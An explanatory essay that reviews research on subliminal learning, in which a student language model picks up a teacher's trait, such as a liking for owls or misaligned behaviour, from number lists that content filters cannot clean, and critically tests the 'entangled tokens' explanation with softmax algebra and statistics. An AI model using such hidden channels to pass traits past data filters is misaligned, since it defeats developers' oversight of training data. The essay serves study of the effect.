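# Entangled tokens: how a number in a prompt can change a language model's stated preference

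## What is subliminal learning, and what did the entangled-token study add?

Subliminal learning occurs when a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) acquires a trait by training on text that another model wrote, although the text has no evident connection with the trait. In the usual example, researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a second copy of the same model, called the student, on those lists, and the student names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025.

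Animals make a harmless trait that is easy to count, but the effect reaches further. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, mention shifted sentiment towards political figures and misaligned behaviour among the traits that other teams have passed from teacher to student. Developers now train many models on the output of other models, and a filter that searches such data for unwanted content finds nothing to remove. A trait can also outlast the first handover. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, made each student the teacher of the next, ten times over, with only digits and punctuation passing between them. The untouched model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers to questions about animals. Owls turned up in 55.6% of the answers after the first step and still in 21.1% after the tenth. (Vo and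 colleagues had picked two of their three starting teachers for producing plenty of usable data, so a randomly drawn teacher might do worse.)

In 2025, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that a list of numbers can transmit a preference for owls because the model's own structure ties particular numbers to particular animals. Judging that idea requires knowing how a model turns text into probabilities and how prompting a model differs from training it.

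### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a short number. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

Meta's newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, while Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026). Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, counts 1,110 such tokens in Llama. This total (10 + 100 + 1,000) includes strings with leading zeros, so "087" has its own token. Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026), so it splits "087" into three tokens.

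Zur and colleagues treat "087" as a token, but they report their results on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, where it isn't one. Their code may explain part of the mismatch. In *Was It Owl a Dream*, an outside researcher who spent one night trying to test the idea describes the code as using 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models interchangeably, and neither is the Qwen model they report on.

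Given some text, a model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, which reflects how well that token would do as the next one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model usually draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

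Softmax never returns exactly zero, so a model told to love owls and then asked for its favourite animal will put most of its probability on "owl" but still leave a little for every number in the vocabulary. These small probabilities become noticeable only over many replies. A token with a probability of one in a thousand should appear about thirty times in 30,000 draws, which is roughly the amount of sampling Zur and colleagues have in mind.

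Softmax also makes tokens compete, because the probabilities must add up to one. If the logit of "all" rises from 1.2 to 2.2 and the other three logits stay the same, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.68, and the probability of "the" falls from 0.33 to 0.19. So if "087" becomes more likely along with "owl", its logit must also have risen by enough to offset this competition. Softmax doesn't explain why the two logits rise together.

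### Prompting and fine-tuning

The easier of two ways to make a model favour owls is to write the preference into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Chatbots usually have a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see. A very short one would be "You love owls". Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. It changes only the context and the model's internal activity, so the instruction is gone when the next conversation starts without the prompt. A model can still improve at a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

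Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The model works through example texts, and at each position a loss measures how badly it predicted the next token. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the new weights are used in every later conversation.

Most experiments on subliminal learning use a cheaper form of fine-tuning with the name LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*:

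$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *r* is the rank, which sets the size of the add-on, and *α* scales its strength. With a low rank, the optimiser can change the matrix in only a few independent directions. Rank matters a good deal for whether a student picks up its teacher's trait.

### The teacher and the student

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, carried out around 10,000 training runs, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a set-up close to the original. The teacher is the ordinary model with a system prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and ends by asking it to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal". The researchers then ask it to do something unrelated to cats, such as continue the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers.

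A filter then discards every reply that has faulty formatting or contains anything besides three-digit numbers and separators, so the word "cat" cannot get through. Nief and colleagues collect 10,000 replies that pass. Vo and colleagues report that the filter in the original experiment removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and that Cloud and colleagues then cut the remainder to 10,000 examples so that each student trained on the same amount.

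The student starts as a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the cat prompt. It makes three training passes over the 10,000 requests and replies, using Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues then ask the student 50 differently worded questions like "What is your favorite animal?", sample 100 answers to each, and record the percentage that contain the animal's name. This string matching is crude and can't properly handle an answer like "wolverine", which a student of a wolf-loving teacher often gives.

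Before any training, Qwen named the owl in 1.3% of answers and the cat in 9.5%. After training with LoRA at rank 8, the rank Cloud and colleagues had used for their open-weight models, the students named the owl in 10.9% of answers and the cat in 39.0%. The owl's rate was highest at rank 64, at 21.4%. By rank 256 the gains had disappeared, with the owl at 2.1% and the cat at 1.2%. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed almost none for the animals tested.

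The effect also depended on the wording around the question. When Nief and colleagues tested the same rank-8 students with an empty system prompt instead of the default one, the owl came up in 1.0% of answers and the cat in 2.6%. So "the student comes to love owls" overstates the result. The student says "owl" more often, sometimes much more often, under conditions close to those of its training.

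Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a preference with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, which shows that subliminal learning does not require LoRA. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is an artifact of LoRA, because in their runs it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues' test used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters against Qwen's seven billion, so it is limited evidence about how large chat models behave. They also found some transfer between unrelated models, though it was usually faint, whereas Cloud and colleagues had found transfer mostly between models with a common origin. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when the two differed in both their initial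 weights and the order of their training data.

### The trace in the numbers

Something about the teacher's lists must differ from the lists of an ordinary model, or the student would have nothing to learn from. Hu and colleagues have a neat way to show that it does. They keep the weights fixed and ask which system prompt would make the teacher's data easiest to predict. Write *s*\* for the prompt that the teacher actually had and *s* for any other candidate. The expected loss on the teacher's replies *y* to requests *x* is then

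$$L(s) = H + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(y\mid x, s)\big)$$

The first term, *H*, is the randomness in the teacher's replies, and no choice of *s* affects it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when *s* equals *s*\*. In principle, one could identify the sentence about cats from enough of the number lists it produced.

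A teacher's animal prompt measurably affects the text it generates, even when that text contains only numbers. Hu and colleagues took number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and measured the loss on held-out lists. The average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's own prompt, 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.523 with no prompt. Hu and colleagues describe fine-tuning on such text as distilling the prompt into the student's weights, which helps explain the student's new preference. Their argument applies to the lists as a whole, however, and does not identify any feature, such as a particular number, that carries the preference.

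### Entangled tokens

Zur and colleagues, a group from Stanford, Northeastern, the Technion and Columbia, looked for individual numbers that could transmit the preference. They published their proposal as a blog post, then as a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. They claim that certain tokens are entangled, meaning that whatever raises the probability of one raises the probability of the other. "Owl" is the concept token, the one that names the preference, and "087" is their standard example of a number entangled with it. On this account, an instruction to love owls makes the teacher write "087" slightly more often. The student learns from the lists to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl", although no owl appears in the data. If that is right, fine-tuning seems unnecessary, and putting the number straight into the prompt should have the same effect. Zur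 and colleagues report that, at least for some animals, a system prompt professing love for the entangled number makes the model more likely to name the matching animal without any training. They call this subliminal prompting.

A prompt that contains one well-chosen number appears to transmit the trait. This is surprising because, in the original report, Cloud and colleagues found that showing a model the teacher's data in its prompt, without training the model on it, did not.

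## How could making "owl" more likely also make "087" more likely?

Zur and colleagues attribute the link between "owl" and "087" to the last step of the model's computation, which turns its internal state into a score for every token. The algebra of that step allows two unrelated tokens to become more likely together. It is much less clear whether the increase is large, or whether it explains how a number in the prompt changes the model's stated preference.

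### The softmax bottleneck

After processing a prompt, a model holds everything it will use to pick the next token in one list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. The length of that list, *d*, is the hidden size. The model also has a vector of the same length for each token in its vocabulary, and these vectors form the rows of the unembedding matrix *W*. The logit of token *i* is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state:

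$$u_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad \text{or, for all tokens at once,} \qquad u = Wh$$

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point in a similar direction, so a model can make "owl" likely by moving *h* towards the vector for "owl".

The vocabulary is far larger than the hidden size. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens for the first generation of Qwen models and a hidden size of 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version. That model computes about 152,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so it cannot set each logit independently. Researchers have called this limit the softmax bottleneck since 2018.

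Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) state this limit exactly in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. A table of the model's log-probabilities would have a row for every token and a column for every possible prompt. Its rank is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the others. Every column of logits is a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*, so the logits have rank at most *d*. Softmax then subtracts one normalising number from all the logits in a column, which can add one to the rank, so the log-probabilities have rank at most *d* + 1. The true log-probabilities of human language could have a rank as high as the size of the vocabulary. If their rank exceeds *d* + 1, the model can only approximate them.

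Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a hidden size of 1 and three tokens, whose "vectors" are the single numbers 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. When *h* is 2.55, the tokens' probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Changing *h* only moves these probabilities along one curve through the possible distributions. Because 0.55 lies between the other two numbers, no value of *h* makes its token the most likely.

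Real language models seem to avoid that extreme consequence. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that could never rank first. They found some in 13 translation models but none in the seven language models. Milder distortion probably occurs. Finlayson and colleagues built a sampling method that corrects for the bottleneck and tested it on the GPT-2 models. When sampling stayed close to the most likely tokens, an automatic measure of similarity to human text improved at all four model sizes. Human judges preferred the corrected text only slightly, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still lists the bottleneck among the things that partly limit language models in practice.

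### What a push towards one token does to another

To see how "owl" could affect "087", write the log-probability of a token as its logit minus the normalising term:

$$\log p_i = w_i \cdot h - A(h), \qquad A(h) = \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}$$

The next step is to find how log *p* changes as *h* moves. As Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, note, the gradient of *A* is the average of all the token vectors, each weighted by its current probability. Call this average *m*. Then

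$$\nabla_h \log p_i = w_i - m, \qquad m = \sum_j p_j w_j$$

The quickest way to raise the probability of token *a* ("owl") is therefore to move *h* a small distance *ε* along *w*ₐ − *m*. The same move changes the log-probability of token *b* ("087") by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_b \approx \varepsilon\,(w_a - m)\cdot(w_b - m)$$

Making "owl" more likely therefore makes "087" more likely if the two vectors lie on the same side of the current average, and less likely if they lie on opposite sides. Swapping *a* and *b* leaves the expression unchanged, so if a small push towards "owl" raises the probability of "087", an equal push towards "087" from the same starting point raises the probability of "owl" by the same proportion. Zur and colleagues rely on this symmetry when they write that the effect also works "vice versa".

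The formula assumes that *h* moves in the direction that raises the probability of "owl" fastest, but *h* could move in other directions. Any step with a positive component along *w*ₐ − *m* makes "owl" more likely. Because *h* has thousands of dimensions, there is nearly always a step that does this and leaves the probability of "087" unchanged.

Steering experiments, in which researchers push a model's internal state towards a chosen concept, show how much the path matters. Park and colleagues pushed Gemma-3-4B from the plain form of a verb towards its third-person form, in a sentence where "maintain" or "operate" could come next. When they moved *h* in a straight line, a good deal of probability leaked to the unrelated word "to" along the way. A path that took softmax into account moved probability almost directly from "maintain" to "maintains". In similar tests, Wang, Zhao and colleagues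 (2026), in *FishBack*, chose the direction with the least side effect on other tokens. Compared with individual rival methods, this cut the disturbance by median factors of 1.8 to 3.6 on two 8-billion-parameter models. Probability does leak between tokens, but how much depends on the direction in which the prompt or the training pushes the model.

### An example with four tokens

A model with a hidden size of 1 makes the competition between tokens easy to see. If "owl" has the vector 1, "087" has 0.5, "512" has −0.5 and "640" has −1, then each token's logit is its vector times *h*.

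| *h* | "owl" | "087" | "512" | "640" | Logit of "087" | "087" as a share of the three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 11% | 7% | 0.5 | 63% |
| 3 | 81% | 18% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 94% |

At *h* = 0 the average vector *m* is 0, and the formula gives 1 × 0.5, which is positive. Both tokens' probabilities rise at first, and at *h* = 0.1 "owl" is at 27.5% and "087" at 26.2%. As "owl" becomes more likely, the average moves towards its vector. At about *h* = 0.91 the average reaches 0.5, the vector of "087", and the probability of "087" stops rising. Beyond that point "087" also loses probability as "owl" gains it. At *h* = 3 the logit of "087" is three times what it was at *h* = 1, but its probability has dropped from 31% to 18%.

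The claim that "increasing the probability of one increases the probability of the other" therefore holds only while "owl" is still fairly unlikely. It no longer holds when the prompt contains "You love owls" followed by a question about the model's favourite animal, because "owl" already has most of the probability. The numbers still keep their ranking relative to one another. The ratio of the probability of "087" to that of "512" depends only on the difference between their vectors, and it grows from 1 at *h* = 0 to about 20 at *h* = 3.

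This affects how one should look for entangled numbers. Zur and colleagues describe taking the number with the highest probability when the model has the owl prompt. *Was It Owl a Dream* describes their procedure differently, as taking the numbers whose logits rose most compared with a neutral prompt. The two rules can pick different numbers, because a number that is popular whatever the prompt would rank high by probability even if owls had no effect on it. "Entangled" refers to a rise, which can only be measured by comparison with a neutral prompt.

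### The three-step hypothesis

Zur and colleagues propose that subliminal learning uses this link in both directions, in three steps. First, the owl prompt makes "owl" more likely even while the teacher is writing numbers. Second, this makes "087" more likely too, so it appears more often in the lists. Third, in the student, making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely.

The toy model shows how the lists could carry a trace of the owl even after a filter removes every word. The last column of the table gives the proportions among the numbers once "owl" is removed, and "087" makes up 33%, 63% or 94% of them, depending on how strongly the prompt pushed. A real teacher writing a list already puts nearly all its probability on numbers, so *m* lies close to the average number vector. In a real model, the effect therefore depends on whether "087" lies further towards "owl" than the average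 number does. Any such tilt would be slight, so under this hypothesis it would take a large sample to show up in the data.

The formula fits best when the student is being trained. The loss on a token is −log *p*, so whenever the student is learning "087", gradient descent pushes the hidden state along *w*_b − *m*, the steepest path assumed above. A steering method can search for a direction with few side effects, but ordinary training has no term in its loss to keep the probability of "owl" from changing.

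Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much the narrow hidden state distorts this training signal. The loss specifies a desired change for every logit, but only the part that passes through *W* reaches the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude was lost, and much of the rest became noise spread over unrelated tokens.

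Godey and Artzi also built a language in which each sequence is one symbol repeated over and over. A small model with a hidden size of 576 learned it with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols, or 28 per dimension. With 32,768 symbols, or 57 per dimension, its output started to include symbols that didn't belong, and with 131,072 it was gibberish. The first-generation 7-billion-parameter Qwen has about 37 tokens per dimension. The comparison is rough, since Godey and Artzi's model had only 106 million parameters outside its token vectors and saw little data, but the experiment does show that training a model with a small hidden size can put probability on tokens unrelated to what it was taught.

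The student learns "087" in the middle of number lists, but the researchers test it on a question about animals. The formula describes one hidden state at one position, so the hypothesis also requires the weight changes to push the hidden state in the same direction in both settings. LoRA might encourage this because it restricts the changes to a few directions, but that restriction does not guarantee it.

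The other difficulty is that Qwen splits numbers into single digits. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8 still does this. Such a model has no vector for "087" that could be close to the vector for "owl", only ten digit vectors that it would have to use for every animal. If the owl prompt pushed the hidden state the same way at each position, it would favour the same digit each time, so the favoured number would look more like "888" than "087". To favour "087", the push must change from one digit to the next, and the layers before the unembedding have to produce that change.

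### How much do the vectors overlap?

Zur and colleagues argue that the hidden state lacks room to give every token its own direction at right angles to all the others, so some tokens end up sharing space. Commenters on their blog post questioned whether a small hidden state means that tokens must interfere. A space with *d* dimensions holds at most *d* vectors at exact right angles, but a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number at almost right angles, because two random directions in it barely overlap.

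The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give the minimum overlap that crowding forces. For *n* vectors in *d* dimensions, the largest cosine between any two of them, ignoring sign, must be at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

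With 152,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, this comes to 0.015, an angle of about 89 degrees. The ideal arrangement, in which all pairs meet at the same angle, is ruled out only beyond *d*(*d* + 1)/2 vectors, which is 8.4 million here, far more than the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues also measured the unembedding vectors of real models from the Qwen2.5, GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, as expected if the vectors were spread out well, although the measurements were noisy.

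Other theoretical results agree that the bottleneck does not force particular pairs of tokens to become entangled. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. According to *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), an output layer can represent every even split among *k* tokens if and only if its width is at least 2*k*. A width of 4,096 is therefore enough for any even split among 2,048 tokens, at least if the vectors can be chosen freely and the logits can grow without limit. Softmax never returns zero, so a model of any width would leave small probabilities on irrelevant tokens, even when the answer is obvious, though Zur and colleagues cite these probabilities as a symptom of the bottleneck.

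Small overlaps might still be enough to support part of the hypothesis. Llama 3 8B has a hidden size of 4,096 and 1,110 number tokens. If all its vectors were random, the cosine between "owl" and a typical number would have a magnitude of about 0.016, but the best match among the 1,110 numbers would reach about 0.05. Suppose the vectors have equal length and the owl prompt moves *h* straight along the "owl" vector, far enough to raise the probability of "owl" from 1% to 99%. The logit of "owl" then rises by 9.2 and that of the best-matched number by 0.46, which makes this number about 1.6 times as likely relative to an unaffected one. If it would normally turn up 30 times in 30,000 draws, it would now turn up about 47 times, which is an easy difference to detect.

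However, a teacher pushed that far towards "owl" could hardly have kept writing numbers. With a tenth of the push, the expected count is 31, and the difference is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

Real vectors aren't random, which could help the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues note that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", and that shared contexts like this push the vectors of different tokens closer together. In their toy models, the vectors of the rarest items also ended up in a small region and overlapped heavily. So training could have placed "owl" and "087" unusually close together. But that closeness would come from what the model learned from its data, and the mismatch between vocabulary and hidden size would not explain it.

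The direct test is to compare the unembedding vector for "owl" with those for "087" and other numbers. Chauhan writes in a blog post on subliminal learning that Zur and colleagues attributed the effect to cosine similarity between these vectors, but they did not report that measurement. Others have since measured how well similarity predicts the size of the effect. Plain cosine similarity would still be an imperfect test, because the formula uses vectors relative to the current average *m*, which differs between a list of numbers and a question about animals.

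### From two outputs to a prompt and an answer

The formula compares two candidates for the same next token. In subliminal prompting, the number is part of the input, and the model outputs the animal several words later. Zur and colleagues connect the two by treating the prompt as a way to increase the probability of "087" directly. But reading "087" as input is different from giving it a high score as output.

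The number enters through another matrix, the input embedding, which assigns each token the vector that the first layer receives. Some models use the same matrix for input and output. Bai and colleagues kept the two separate in the first Qwen models because that performed better, so two tokens with similar output vectors there need not have similar input vectors. From the input, the signal then has to pass through every layer and across to the position where the model answers. Wang and colleagues write the effect of a small change *δh* at an earlier layer as

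$$\Delta h_{\text{final}} \approx J\,\delta h$$

where the matrix *J* summarises all the layers in between. The unembedding matrix does not determine *J*. A number could push the answer towards "owl" through these layers while the two output vectors stood at right angles, and two closely aligned output vectors would not guarantee that the number had any effect from the prompt.

Commenters proposed two experiments that would tell these cases apart. The first would ask the model to repeat the word "owl" and check whether "087" is more likely than other numbers at the position where "owl" should appear, which would test the link between outputs. The second would take the input vector of "087", remove the direction that distinguishes owls from another animal, and check whether the number loses its effect. The blog post reports neither experiment.

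The output link could still play a part if mentioning a number makes the model more likely to produce it later, including where it should name an animal. The hidden state there would shift towards "087" and, because their output vectors overlap, towards "owl". The overlap would have to be substantial for this to have much effect on the answer. If the two vectors had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.05, and the hidden state moved straight along the "087" vector, raising "owl" from 1% to 50% would also raise the logit of "087" by about 92, so the model would answer "087".

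## What happens when an entangled number is put in the prompt?

A direct way to test for a link between "087" and "owl" is to mention the number to a model and then ask it about animals. Zur and colleagues do this in two separate conversations with the same model:

1. They tell the model in its system prompt that it loves owls, and ask for its favourite animal.
2. "Owl" is the most likely answer, as expected. They skip it and look further down the list of probabilities for the highest-placed number token.
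3. They start afresh, with no owl in the prompt. The system prompt now has the model love the number they found, as in "You love the number 087".
4. They ask for its favourite animal again, and compare the probability of "owl" with its usual value.

Only the number passes from one conversation to the other.

Zur and colleagues follow the prompt templates of the original experiment, so "You love the number 087" is probably shorthand for a longer prompt. Velmurugan, who uses the same protocol, prints a prompt that tells the model it loves the number, thinks about it all the time and counts it as its favourite. It ends with "Imbue your answers with your love for the number", which comes close to asking the model to let the number affect its answers on other subjects. A passing mention of "087" would be a much weaker prompt, and these experiments don't show that it would have the same effect.

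Velmurugan also starts the model's reply with "My favorite animal is the", so that an animal should come next. One pass through the model then gives a probability for every animal, but this score covers only the first token of the animal's name. According to *Was It Owl a Dream*, the ten animals in Zur and colleagues' published data include the sea turtle and the sea otter. Both names would normally start with the token "sea", so a first-token score can't distinguish them.

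### The results reported for Qwen

In the largest effect that Zur and colleagues describe, putting "You love the number 23" in the system prompt raises the probability of "cat" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 1% to 90%. This multiplies the odds of "cat" by about 890, which requires its logit to rise by 6.8 relative to the alternatives. Fine-tuning had a much smaller effect in Nief and colleagues' runs, where "cat" rose from 9.5% to 39.0% of answers.

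The 1% and 9.5% starting points are for the same untrained model. Nief and colleagues sampled full answers to 50 differently worded questions, whereas Zur and colleagues seem to have read off the probability for a single wording. If the baseline can differ ninefold between two ways of asking, the 90% figure could also change a lot with the question.

The result for the owl is harder to interpret. Zur and colleagues write that "owl" jumps "from 1% probability to the top 5 most likely tokens", which gives a probability before and a rank after. A token with a probability of 1% can already be in second place if the first token has nearly all the probability. The token in fifth place can't have more than 20%, and it may have far less than 1%. The probability of "owl" may therefore have risen a lot, a little or not at all. "Owl" and "087" have become the standard example of entanglement, but the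 evidence for "cat" and "23" is much stronger.

### Twelve animals against seven

Zur and colleagues tested 18 animals. Prompting worked for 12 of them, while fine-tuning had worked for seven in the original report. Both methods worked for bear, cat and penguin, and neither worked for bull, dog and lion. Zur and colleagues infer from this overlap that token entanglement drives both effects.

The counts alone don't support that. If prompting and fine-tuning were unrelated, we would still expect about 4.7 of the 18 animals (12 × 7 / 18) to respond to both and about 3.7 to respond to neither. With these totals, the number that respond to neither is always one less than the number that respond to both. If three animals responded to neither, at least four responded to both, so the animals named must be only examples of the overlap. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about four or five. If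 all seven animals that responded to fine-tuning also responded to prompting, that would be better evidence, because unrelated methods would overlap completely only about one time in 40.

Even a large overlap could have another explanation. Some animals may be easy to bring out with any method because the model is already close to naming them. The cat is one of the more common answers from an untrained Qwen, at least in Nief and colleagues' version of the test, so a small disturbance of any kind might be enough to make the model name it. Both methods could bring out bears and penguins for the same reason, even if no particular number is tied to them.

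Zur and colleagues also point to the higher success rate of prompting, but the difference between 12 and seven is weak evidence too. The most favourable case for prompting is that it worked for every animal that fine-tuning had moved, and for five more. Even then, if the two methods were equally likely to succeed, all five disagreements would favour the same method one time in 16. Any other overlap consistent with the totals would make the evidence weaker. They also don't state how far a probability has to rise to count as a success.

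### Which model produced "087"?

Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so if Zur and colleagues searched for an entangled token in Qwen, the search could not have returned "087" or "23". The highest-ranked number token would have to be a digit from 0 to 9. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) confirmed the digit splitting for two-digit numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Zur and colleagues name.

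This doesn't cast doubt on the effect itself. Qwen's tokenizer splits the "23" in "You love the number 23" into a "2" and a "3", and that pair could shift the model's answer towards cats. But the mismatch leaves it unclear how anyone found the number 23, and what it would mean to call it an entangled token.

*Was It Owl a Dream* reports that Zur and colleagues' code uses Llama, so they may have found their numbers in Llama and then tried them on Qwen. If so, the link between "23" and "cat" would have to hold in two models that different companies trained separately, each with its own output matrix. That would be more surprising than the finding they report, and the softmax bottleneck would not predict it. Crowding might force some tokens to overlap in each model, but there is no reason why the same number and animal should overlap in both.

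The reported results might also come from Llama, with Qwen named by mistake. In that case, the animals for which prompting worked and those for which fine-tuning worked might have been identified in different models. Zur and colleagues' search for entangled numbers in the training data might also have mixed two models, since Qwen wrote the lists in that data.

They could also have scored Qwen's digits in sequence. The probability of "087" is then the probability of "0", times the probability of "8" after "0", times the probability of "7" after "08". In logarithms, the score of a number *y* with *k* digits is a sum:

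$$S(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Velmurugan tried this on two small models from the newer Qwen3 family, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. For each of 18 animals, he measured how likely each number was when the prompt professed love for the animal, and how likely the animal was when the prompt professed love for the number. If the link runs in both directions, the two sets of scores should rise and fall together across the numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the average correlation was slightly positive, at 0.11. In Qwen it depended on how he scored the numbers:

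| Numbers compared | Score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits only | Sum over all digits | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| Three digits only | First digit only | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| One to three digits | Sum over all digits | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| One to three digits | Average per digit | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| One to three digits | Average per digit, adjusted for length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

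The only sizeable positive correlations come from averaging over digits, and they are an artefact of length. Suppose a model that should name an animal gives a first digit a probability of one in a million, and each later digit one in ten, because it has already started a number. The logarithms are −13.8 for the first digit and −2.3 for each of the others. A three-digit number then averages −6.1 per digit and a one-digit number −13.8, so the longer number scores higher although it is a hundred times less likely. If longer numbers in the prompt also happen to make the animals more likely, the two scores will correlate even if no particular number is linked to any animal. The correlation disappeared when Velmurugan compared numbers only with others of the same length. "23" and "087" differ in length, so anyone who ranks such numbers in Qwen has to allow for length.

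Velmurugan's result shows that the pattern found in Llama, where one token stands for the whole number, does not simply reappear when the digits are scored together. It doesn't refute the claim about "23" and "cat", because his models have less than a quarter of the parameters of the Qwen model in the blog post, and a correlation over a thousand numbers can be near zero even if a few of them have strong effects.

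There is also a hint that the exact tokens in the prompt matter less than the word "entangled" implies. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, reports that prompting a model to love an entangled number raised its probability of naming an animal from 1% to 93%. The effect sometimes persisted when the number was written in Roman, Chinese or Thai numerals. Those forms use different tokens, so the effect would be hard to explain by the vector of one token, such as "087".

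*Was It Owl a Dream* points out that owls are not among the ten animals in Zur and colleagues' published data, so the data can't settle which model they used for the owl. Cats are missing too. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, write that Zur and colleagues tested four animals, but the blog post has 18. The project's website promises a new version "in the next week or two" but links only to a demo and the code. The later workshop paper, which lists ten authors instead of the blog post's six, may be that version. Until someone establishes which model produced "087", the number is best treated as an illustration.

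### What a full test would include

The most obvious comparison missing from the blog post is with random numbers. Unlike an ordinary prompt, a prompt that professes love for any number is about love and favourites, and asks for answers full of feeling. If "You love the number 512" also made the model name cats, there would be nothing special about "23". The blog post can't rule this out by comparing the entangled number with the model's usual answer.

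Random numbers would also help in the search for entangled tokens, because that search always picks some number. *Was It Owl a Dream* looks at how much each number's logit changed when the prompt professed love for an animal. For the peacock, the most affected numbers all rose by about 9. For the octopus, the highest change was −0.06, so no number gained, but the search would still pick one as entangled. The peacock's rise is also weaker evidence than it appears, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A rise that all the numbers share may reflect a shift across the whole vocabulary, so the relevant measure is how far one number rises above the others.

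Testing every number in Llama takes only 1,110 prompts, one per number, because each prompt gives the probabilities of all the animals. Velmurugan scored the whole set for his 18 animals. Such results let us rank the numbers by how much each raises the probability of "owl" and see where "087", the number from the original search, falls. A number picked at random would land in the top ten less than 1% of the time, so a high rank for "087" would be evidence that the link runs in both directions.

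The full table also guards against lucky picks. Suppose each number shifted the logit of "cat" by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The largest of 1,110 such shifts would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations above the average, so a standard deviation of about 2 would be enough to produce the reported rise of 6.8 by chance. Choosing the number only by its probability under the cat prompt avoids this problem, because the choice doesn't depend on the number's effect on "cat". Zur and colleagues don't report how many candidates they tried for each animal. Chauhan and Shah, who tested 56 animals, report the best result among the numbers they tried for each one, and a best result is nearly always a rise. If each number were as likely to lower an animal's probability as to raise it, at least one of ten independent numbers would raise it in 1,023 of 1,024 cases.

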